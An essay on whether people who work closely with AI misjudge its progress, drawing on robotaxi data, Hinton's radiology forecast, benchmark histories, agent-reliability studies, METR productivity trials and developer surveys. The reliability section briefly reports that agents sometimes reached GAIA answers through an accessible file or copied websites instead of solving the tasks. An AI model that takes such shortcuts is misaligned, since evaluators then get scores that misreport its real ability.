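By January 2024, some sceptics of self-driving cars felt vindicated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), because authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets for blocking traffic, getting in the way of emergency crews and occasionally injuring someone. But the order applied only to Cruise, and Waymo kept driving. Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 by 2026, in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit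 A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports regulators' data showing 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September, though the cars carried nobody for nearly half their miles.

Waymo's own safety data, reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), cover 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than human drivers on the same streets.

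Rare events still cause trouble for driverless taxis. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after three of the company's cars drove into a construction zone and another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market. Brooks says in his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* that the key measure of success is how often humans have to intervene.

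Someone who watched the 2005 race and expected robotaxis within a few years was about fifteen years too early. Giving up on them in 2023 would also have been a mistake, because rides then increased tenfold. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), attributes many bad predictions to confusing the time scales of research and deployment. Language models probably reach users faster after a good demonstration than cars do, because a company can update software for everyone in a day instead of opening city by city.

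### Hinton and the radiologists

On 24 November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though The New Republic quotes him as allowing that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that neither of the two prominent AI researchers on stage with Hinton, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, objected.

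The ten years ended in November 2026, and hospitals still want radiologists. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). The Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55% since the forecast, to 400, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* in Radiology Business. The doctor who wrote the New Republic article was a junior in college when Hinton spoke, and knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. When he wrote the article, eight years after Hinton spoke, some centres had backlogs of months.

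Hinton's advice was plainly wrong, but his prediction about what AI could do is harder to judge. Some health-system leaders say AI could already replace large parts of radiology if regulations allowed it, and they point to better results in breast screening. Seth, a radiologist at a company that sells AI to radiologists, reports this view in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* but rejects it, arguing that the job involves judgement as well as reading images. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Smithsonian Magazine that even a system that is more reliable on average will make some mistakes a human wouldn't. Someone then has to check every decision to find the few bad ones.

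AI has so far made some of radiologists' work quicker. According to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), one Mayo radiologist helped develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image.

Hinton seems to have made the mistake Brooks described, of assuming that a system that reads scans well is ready for the job of a person who reads scans well. But Hinton was as close to the models as anyone, so watching AI from a distance can't explain his error. He and the researchers on stage with him were far from the clinic. Kawthalkar recalls in *Should I have become a radiologist?* that few people in radiology took AI seriously at the time. They turned out to be right about their jobs, perhaps because they knew what the work involved, or perhaps because they hadn't thought much about AI.

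Another radiologist, Andrew Moriarity, told Issue Number One (2026) that healthcare AI is much closer to where self-driving cars were in 2010 than to where they are now. If he is right, Hinton's forecast may have been many years early, and the people who now laugh at it could be making the same mistake that robotaxi sceptics made in 2023.

### Progress that distance hides

Outsiders can also underrate progress, because most of them have little use for the abilities that are improving fastest. The earlier example of the engineer used a formula in which the odds of success equal the time horizon divided by the length of the task. When the horizon grows from one hour to eight, the success rate rises from 11% to 50% on eight-hour tasks but only from 92% to 99% on five-minute tasks, so a casual user who asks for five-minute jobs could reasonably report that little has changed.

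At the start of 2025, the journalist Garrison Lovely noted in TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* that in June 2023 the best model had barely beaten chance on the hardest set of PhD-level science questions designed to be difficult to answer with a web search. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1 had outscored human experts in those subjects. On a test of fixing real software problems, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Some of that rise may not reflect greater skill, since OpenAI reported in 2026 that leading models had been trained on some of the test's problems.

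Few people do graduate-level science or repair open-source software, so few saw these gains for themselves. Other people still saw chatbots invent facts and miscount the letters in "strawberry", and sceptics shared these mistakes. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, with large gains on several difficult tests, many mainstream news sites didn't mention it, and some major papers were running headlines that suggested AI was slowing down.

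The news that reaches outsiders can therefore lead them to overrate or underrate progress. A striking video raises their expectations, and a viral blunder or a few months of dull chatbot answers lowers them. Lovely bases his argument on published test results, which any outsider can read without using the models.

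## How long do the failures that practitioners point to last?

Practitioners can name many things that current models get wrong. If most of these failures disappear within a few years, a practitioner who generalises from them will expect too little progress. If they survive several generations of models, she knows something that a reader of benchmark charts may miss. Critics have publicly named quite a few failures on known dates, so we can check what became of them.

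### Old failures in new papers

Even specialists sometimes judge current systems by the failures of older ones. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, documented this among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. He used "underclaiming" for scholarly claims that make the best systems sound much less capable than they are. He thought that researchers trying to avoid hype had overcorrected after a series of studies exposed weaknesses behind earlier success stories.

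His main example began in 2017, when Jia and Liang published an algorithm that added misleading text to passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The additions didn't fool people, but the best system in the study scored 39 out of 100 on the altered passages, against 81 on the originals. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 on the altered passages, which halved the shortfall from a perfect score but was still 20 points below its score on the originals. Yet an award-winning paper from 2020 cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". A reader of that paper would not have known about the improvement.

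Studies of failures also tend to come out well after the models they examine. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 NLP conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, which Google released in 2018. The median delay between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years, and at another conference later in 2021 it was two. Anyone who reads such papers alongside announcements of new models is comparing the weaknesses of older models with the strengths of newer ones.

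A delay of a few years can make a conclusion about the limits of models wrong. BERT did slightly worse than chance on a set of Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles from Yudkowsky's anecdote about the conference panel. DeBERTa, a 2020 model with nearly the same architecture, scored 96%. The panellist who said in 2017 that nobody would reach 80 to 90% within two years may still have been right, because DeBERTa came about three years later. But a researcher who took BERT's score as a limit on language models would have been proved wrong within two years.

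Bowman also criticised conclusions drawn from tests that people build by trying to break a model and keeping only the examples it gets wrong. That model necessarily scores zero, and similar models do badly whatever their general ability. An engineer who remembers only the prompts that broke her model is judging it from a similarly skewed sample.

Bowman's account counts somewhat against the view that daily contact with models causes underestimates, because the researchers he criticised were relying on results from outdated models. He expected people who run a deployed system, and can see that it works, to distrust researchers who say that it understands nothing. If he is right, working with the newest models protects people from relying on outdated results. But he collected examples and didn't measure how common underclaiming was, and citing an old result carelessly is different from forecasting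 slow progress.

### The bet on image composition

In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw the objects a user asked for but often couldn't arrange them as instructed. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it would put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing ability compositionality, which roughly means combining parts in the right relation to each other. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected a few months of research to solve most such problems. A reader called Vitor replied that DALL-E 2 failed because it lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI.

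Alexander and his opponent bet on five image prompts. One asked for a stained-glass-style picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder carrying a key. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, an image model could get three of the five right in every detail, with ten attempts at each. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the history of the bet. Other judges sometimes disagreed with Alexander.

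| Date | Model | Prompts right, out of five | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | OpenAI's DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 4 | A LessWrong contributor |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, confirmed by the bet's referee |

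Alexander first claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022). He withdrew the claim after staff at Surge AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, accepted only the picture of a man looking at a cat in a top hat. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gives the more generous verdict on Imagen 3, faulting only the library scene. The failure therefore lasted between two and a half and three years, depending on the judge.

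Vitor and Alexander both misjudged how long the failure would last. Vitor had thought it was a deep limit, and Alexander had expected it to disappear within months. Other people also expected quick progress. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) records a community forecast of 90% from 85 forecasters, but no model won the bet that year.

The terms were lenient in allowing ten attempts at each prompt, so the bet tested capability much more than reliability. GPT-4o did better than the bet required, getting all five pictures right on the first try.

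In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded that the bet's specific terms had been met but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. Alexander himself had supplied some evidence for Marcus's view. He asked GPT-4o for an image of a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key, and the model couldn't get every detail right. Alexander thought it had run into something like the limits of human working memory, which better planning would overcome.

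By April 2026 models could handle stranger scenes. Willison (2026), a programmer who tests new models by asking them for a pelican riding a bicycle, discussed a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut who is riding the pelican. But someone had chosen that picture to share, and the model had added a road sign that wasn't in the prompt.

### Sums, common sense and puzzles

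Alexander recalls that in 2020 OpenAI's GPT-2 failed to add two and one, and that Marcus concluded it was time to consider investing in approaches other than making models larger. Later that year, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published similar examples for GPT-3. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it and dying.

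Models no longer have trouble with two plus one. By 2025, according to Alexander, they could multiply two-digit numbers without writing out the steps, but often failed with three-digit numbers. He also quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, who compared working with an AI model to advising a mediocre but not completely incompetent graduate student. The juice example is harder to score because a model can continue the same story differently each time, so a single ending, good or bad, is weak evidence.

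In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Marcus asked which of his claims had turned out to be wrong. He wrote that his main claim had been about the limits of scaling up training data alone, and that hallucination and reasoning were still unsolved. A commenter pointed out that models now handle his GPT-2 examples. Both can be right, because developers have changed how they train models as well as how much data they use. When an error disappears, we can't tell from that alone whether scaling removed it.

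The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, has the most clearly dated scores. In the first version, from 2019, a solver must work out a rule from a few examples made of small coloured grids. The first two versions test what ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* calls "passive fluid intelligence". The third puts AI agents in unfamiliar interactive games without instructions, and people can solve all of the games.

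GPT-3 scored 0% on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark in 2020. OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7% in December 2024, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. When the second version came out in March 2025, the best public systems scored in single digits, but Google reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro less than a year later. The third version came out in March 2026, when the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the software around it.

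### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3's test software

That software, called a harness, passes each move between the game and the model and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* reports results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on its previous work.

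In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI said it had been puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that could solve open problems in mathematics. Turning on retained reasoning and condensed conversations roughly tripled the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

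ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later reported both of Astra's scores, 99.9% in the Provider Adapter and 62.7% in the Standard harness. The higher score cost about $19,000 and the lower one about $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. In that harness, Astra's score was still about eight times Sol's.

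People who prefer the Standard harness can argue that a benchmark should test every model under the same conditions. OpenAI's side can argue that customers use the model with its memory on, and that a person playing a new game isn't made to forget her reasoning after each move. The disagreement matters to practitioners because part of what looked like a weakness of the model in July came from the setup. Changing the settings can remove that kind of failure overnight, and an engineer who blames the model will misjudge how long the failure will last.

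### Named failures and their dates

| Failure | Pointed out | Overcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading passages with misleading text added | 2017 | About half by 2019 | Score rose from 39 to 69, according to Bowman |
| Winograd schemas | 2017 | By 2020 | DeBERTa scored 96%, according to Bowman |
| Adding two and one | 2020 | By 2025 at the latest | Models could multiply two-digit numbers, according to Astral Codex Ten |
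| Combining objects in a picture | June 2022 | December 2024 to June 2025 | Five named prompts, though harder ones still failed |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Mostly by December 2024 | 75.7%, then 97.5% in July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Mostly by February 2026 | 77.1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | At least partly by September 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |

Most of these failures lasted between one and five years, so an engineer who took any of them for a permanent limit would have been wrong. The more recent failures were shorter, but this is weaker evidence that progress is speeding up than it seems, because the tests differ. People who write new benchmarks also tend to leave out tasks that models can already do, so scores start low however fast AI is improving.

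### What has lasted

Models still make things up. In a survey of more than 80,000 people around the world that Anthropic published in 2026, unreliability was the most common concern. This category covered hallucinations, other inaccuracies and the work of checking for them. But the survey can't show whether errors are becoming rarer, since people who rely on a model more may worry more about each mistake.

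Uneven performance on similar tasks has lasted too. The software engineer who compared models to a professor's best student wrote in 2026 that even Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could fail one task and do very well on an extremely similar one. A Stanford report from the same year, covered in VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*, found that frontier models still struggled to use tools correctly and follow policy rules.

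Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of weakness directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running them as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that may require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used the 26 of its 50 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors.

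Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, made some tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were. They used the results to score consistency, robustness and predictability from 0 to 1, and averaged these scores into an overall reliability score. They scored safety separately because a rare disaster may barely change an average.

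The figures below, from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, compare the least and most accurate of the 15 agents.

| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Same outcome on repeated attempts | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Stated confidence matches success rate | 0.36 | 0.80 |
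| More confident when right than when wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The most accurate agent had a quarter of the least accurate agent's error rate, though about half its shortfall from perfect reliability. Most of the improvement in reliability came from confidence estimates, as newer agents are much better at judging how often they succeed overall. But the most accurate agent could hardly tell which of its answers were wrong, and the best of the 15 scored only 0.75 on a measure of this ability. Reliability improved somewhat on τ-bench, but on the more open-ended GAIA tasks GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

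These scores don't mean that practitioners see as many failures as they used to. For repeated attempts, the consistency score on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds on 10% of its attempts at every task scores 0.64, the same as one that succeeds on 90%. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures this way to separate how often agents fail from how they fail.

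The scores do fit a common complaint from practitioners. If an agent can't flag its own mistakes, somebody has to check all of its work, as in radiology. So an engineer could see accuracy rise steeply, still spend almost as much time checking, and feel that little had changed.

*New Paper* (Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan), which introduced the draft results, reported that consistency on repeated attempts ranged from 30% to 75%, but its formula mistakenly gave a zero to any task on which an agent had both succeeded and failed. With the formula corrected and newer models added, the range is 55% to 87%. The researchers also found that agents could sometimes reach the answers to GAIA tasks, in a file they had access to or on websites that had copied them. After the researchers closed these routes and ran newer models, reliability still lagged behind accuracy. Press coverage such as Kahn's *AI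 agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging* (2026) predates the corrections.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that reliability could be improving quickly even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend in their draft continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable within three years. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before. They also concede that unpredictable errors may stop mattering once they are rare enough, but they would want between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy for unsupervised high-stakes work. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and its data end before GPT-6 Astra.

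### Specific failures and general weaknesses

The dated table lists specific failures on a particular sum, five prompts and a fixed set of puzzles, but the failures that have lasted are general weaknesses, which show up in new examples as developers fix the old ones. GPT-2 couldn't add two and one, and in 2025 better models had trouble multiplying three-digit numbers in their heads. GPT-4o drew the astronaut's fox correctly but got a more complicated fox wrong. Both weaknesses remained, but it took harder tasks to expose them.

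So a practitioner who says that models can't do some specific thing will probably be wrong within a few years. Practitioners who predict that models will keep failing unpredictably at something have been right so far, but that prediction is little help in estimating the rate of progress, because it was true of GPT-2 and is still true of GPT-6 Astra. To forecast progress, they have to specify how hard a task must be before the weakness appears and how quickly that level of difficulty is changing. Vitor had to do something similar to bet on his belief that image models lacked a general ability, because a judge could only score five prompts.

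Lists of overcome failures are also selective. Alexander wrote his history of the bet because he had won it, and his claim that models have so far done everything people said required "real understanding" rests on examples he picked after the fact. A failure also needs a clear definition before anyone can declare it over, which keeps vague but important weaknesses off the list. The bet's five prompts, which thousands of blog readers have argued over, are not a random sample of what image models got wrong in 2022. Well-known failures may disappear sooner than others because developers hear about them and can train models on similar examples.

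Lists of lasting failures have the opposite problem, because anyone who looks for mistakes can fill a page with them as long as models still make some. Bowman noted that researchers are likely to retest successes on each new generation of models but not failures, so a weakness can disappear without anyone reporting it. Rabanser and colleagues partly guarded against these problems by choosing their measures before running the experiments. A fairer test of practitioners' judgement would take a random sample of the failures they met in one month and rerun each one on every later model.

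## Do people who use the models every day judge them accurately?

Rerunning old failures would test how well practitioners judge what models can't do, but not whether they know how much AI helps them, which also shapes how good they think it is now. Software developers are good subjects for that question because many use AI all day and researchers can time their work.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

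*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 experienced developers, all regular contributors to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

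Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested. They completed 136 tasks with AI available and 110 without.

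The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. Both groups read a detailed description of the trial and could earn up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate prediction.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on working time | Time for a job that takes an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
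| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, which is roughly the range of values that fit the data. The study had only 16 developers, so the exact size of the slowdown is doubtful. It is more certain that the developers misjudged AI's effect. Even if AI slowed them by only 2%, their estimate that it had saved them 20% was off by more than 20 percentage points.

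Yudkowsky's argument would also lead us to expect the opposite error. These developers often saw AI fail, accepting fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and still thought it had helped much more than it had. The machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at frontier AI companies, forecast no better than the economists. Knowing the projects seems to have helped a little, since the developers' forecasts were the least wrong.

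The slowdown may not apply to other kinds of programming. Becker and colleagues found some evidence that AI helped less on jobs the developers already knew well, and that it struggled with large projects and their unwritten rules. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 96 Google engineers, in which AI shortened a complex task by an estimated 21% or so, though with a wide confidence interval. A developer in that trial who expected to save 20% would have been about right.

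### Why experience didn't correct the error

After weeks of work, the developers had lowered their estimate of the time saving by four percentage points, but they would have had to lower it by 43 to be accurate. Those who had used Cursor before the trial were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. They accept that much longer experience might have made a difference.

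The developers' forecasts of how long a job would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. They could tell a long job from a short one, but they did each job only once, so they couldn't tell how long it would have taken under the other condition. The researchers could estimate the difference by averaging over many jobs randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, but a developer at work can only guess.

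The developers may have made that guess partly because working with AI felt easier. One said it "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. In the screen recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent time writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output instead, and slightly more time than without AI doing nothing visible on screen. Time spent this way might well feel shorter. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which could be a sensible choice if it made their work more pleasant.

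### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. AI now cut working time by an estimated 18% for the original developers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become less willing to work without AI. More of them refused to join a study that would forbid AI on half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand, and another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably made this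 worse. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

A study can miss a large benefit from AI if developers keep even a few tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has ten jobs. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the last takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts her total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If she keeps the last job out of the study, the researchers will find no saving.

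METR therefore thinks the true savings were probably larger than its estimates. But it has only the developers' own estimates of how much time AI would have saved on the tasks they held back, and the first trial showed how wrong such estimates can be. METR can't tell whether the developer with the 20-hour jobs was right or was making the same mistake as the original 16, because nobody timed those jobs.

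### Estimates compared with transcripts

In a smaller METR study from early 2026, users estimated less benefit from AI than the researchers did. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful work without AI. Dividing this estimate by the time the staff had spent gave speed-ups of between about 1.5 and 13 times. When several staff members estimated their own speed-up over a few days, every estimate was below the calculated figure.

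This is weak evidence that users had become too modest. The calculated speed-up depends on a model's guess about how long the work would have taken by hand, and METR could check that guess against only 34 staff estimates. The model's guess was higher than the staff's in most of those cases, and METR treats the calculated speed-up as a rough upper limit on the real one. The staff had also probably heard more than most people about their employer's earlier trial.

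In a separate survey that ran from February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 software engineers, researchers, academics and managers how much AI had helped them. The median answers were that they worked three times as fast but that their work was worth only 1.4 to 2 times as much. People can honestly give both answers, because a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may add little to her project.

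METR had no measurements to compare with these answers, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. It looked closely at seven people who claimed, on at least two questions, that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that its earlier findings had made its staff more realistic, though they may also have overcorrected or had different kinds of work. If METR is right, hearing about a measured result corrected people's estimates more than using the tools did.

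### Trust among developers

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. In its 2025 survey, which had about 49,000 responses, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI output, up from 31% the year before, and 33% trusted it, down from 43%, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025). The share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84%. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that among the most experienced developers, 20% highly distrusted AI and only about 3% highly trusted it.

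Although developers with more years of programming trust AI less, those who use it more trust it more. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users trusted AI in 2025, compared with 30% of weekly users. If seeing failures were the main influence on trust, daily users should trust AI least, because they see the most failures. But developers who lose faith in a tool tend to stop using it every day, so the survey can't show that use builds trust.

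It also doesn't show which group is right. Experienced developers may notice flaws that beginners miss, or they may work on the kind of large, old projects where AI did badly in METR's first trial. They also use AI somewhat less. In a February 2026 survey of almost 900 developers, 56% of experienced developers used it every day at work, compared with 68% of those early in their careers.

The main 2026 survey asked about trust in a new way. The figures below come from Stack Overflow (2026) and cover 14,304 people.

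| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily check the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| I don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the answers that include some trust and reports an increase from 31% in 2025 to more than 87% in 2026. Much of that increase could come from the new wording. A developer who distrusted the accuracy of AI in 2025 could say in 2026, without changing her mind, that she trusts it when she can easily check the output. LibNanews' *Developers* points out that the respondents are also volunteers, whom Stack Overflow recruited partly through its own site and mailing list.

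Developers' general attitude toward AI tools changed much less. More than 70% were positive in 2023 and 2024, 60% in 2025 and 62% in 2026. Between the last two surveys, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from under four hours to at least 16. Developers' attitudes are therefore a poor guide to how fast AI is improving, either because expectations rose almost as fast as the models improved or because attitudes depend mostly on other things, such as job security.

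In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of developers used AI to write code in areas they knew well, where they could check its work, and only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. That is a sensible precaution, but AI slowed developers most on familiar work in the 2025 trial. Newer models may have changed that.

### Distrusting the answers and overrating the help

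Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies “trust gap” in AI development tools* reports that in 2025 nearly half of developers distrusted AI's accuracy, and 69% of developers who used AI agents said the agents made them more productive. These are different groups of people, but one person could hold both opinions, because productivity depends on how long it takes to check an answer and what happens afterwards, as well as on whether the answer is right.

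Suppose a developer has a job that takes an hour by hand. Asking an AI tool and waiting takes ten minutes, checking the result takes 15, and tidying it up, if it is usable, takes another 15. A usable result saves her 20 minutes, while an unusable one adds 25 because she still has to do the whole job herself. If 44% of results are usable, her average job takes about 65 minutes, 9% longer than without AI.

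She could know that most results are unusable and still believe the tool saves time. To find out whether it does, she would have to add up the minutes she spent on prompts, checks and failed attempts over many jobs, which few people do. Her distrust adds to that time because it makes her check everything. In METR's first trial, 75% of developers said they read every line of AI-generated code. Participants in the algorithm-aversion experiments lost confidence in a model after seeing its errors, but they also saw the correct answers, so they could score its accuracy.

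By the same arithmetic, if 80% of results were usable, her average job would take 49 minutes, 18% less than without AI. If she had believed all along that AI saved her about 20% of her time, she would notice no change, although the tool had gone from slowing her down to speeding her up. Overrating the help she gets today could therefore make her underrate progress. It's unclear how often this happens. Some developers in METR's second trial reported very large speed-ups, so they at least hadn't kept to their old estimates.

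Respondents to METR's 2026 survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and they expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. By these estimates, the multiplier grew by about 54% in the first year and would grow by only 25% in the second. The forecast could be sound even if models improve as fast as before, because much of the respondents' work may depend on things that better models won't speed up.

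## Do practitioners expect slower progress than outsiders?

The people METR surveyed in 2026 were mostly professionals in technical jobs, so their answers can't show whether working closely with AI lowers expectations. Testing that requires asking practitioners and outsiders the same questions. If working closely with AI makes people expect too little progress, or distance from it makes them expect too much, practitioners should forecast less progress than outsiders. Surveys can check this without waiting for the outcome, and the most detailed one has mostly found that practitioners forecast more.

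### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report its first three surveys in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The experts were 76 computer scientists (more than half of them professors), 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy staff (mostly from think tanks and research institutes).

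The panel also included 60 superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Most earned the label by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The last group was 1,400 members of the public.

Each survey has five or six questions, with past data and written rules for deciding the right answer. Panellists can win prizes for accuracy. For many quantities they give a low, a middle and a high forecast, and they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below the low one and a 25% chance of exceeding the high one. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29.

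Murphy and colleagues recruited the public sample mostly from people who had put a lot of effort into earlier studies on an online research platform, so it is not typical of people who watch AI from afar. They then weighted the answers to match the US population.

### Experts expected more than the public

The first three surveys had 14 questions whose answers clearly implied faster or slower progress. Most asked about several dates and many asked for all three numbers, so they produced 68 forecasts to compare. The public expected significantly less progress than the experts in 71% of these forecasts and significantly more in 21%. The groups did not clearly differ in the other 9%.

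| Question | Median expert | Median member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2027 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
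| The same share, 2040 | 25% | 15% |

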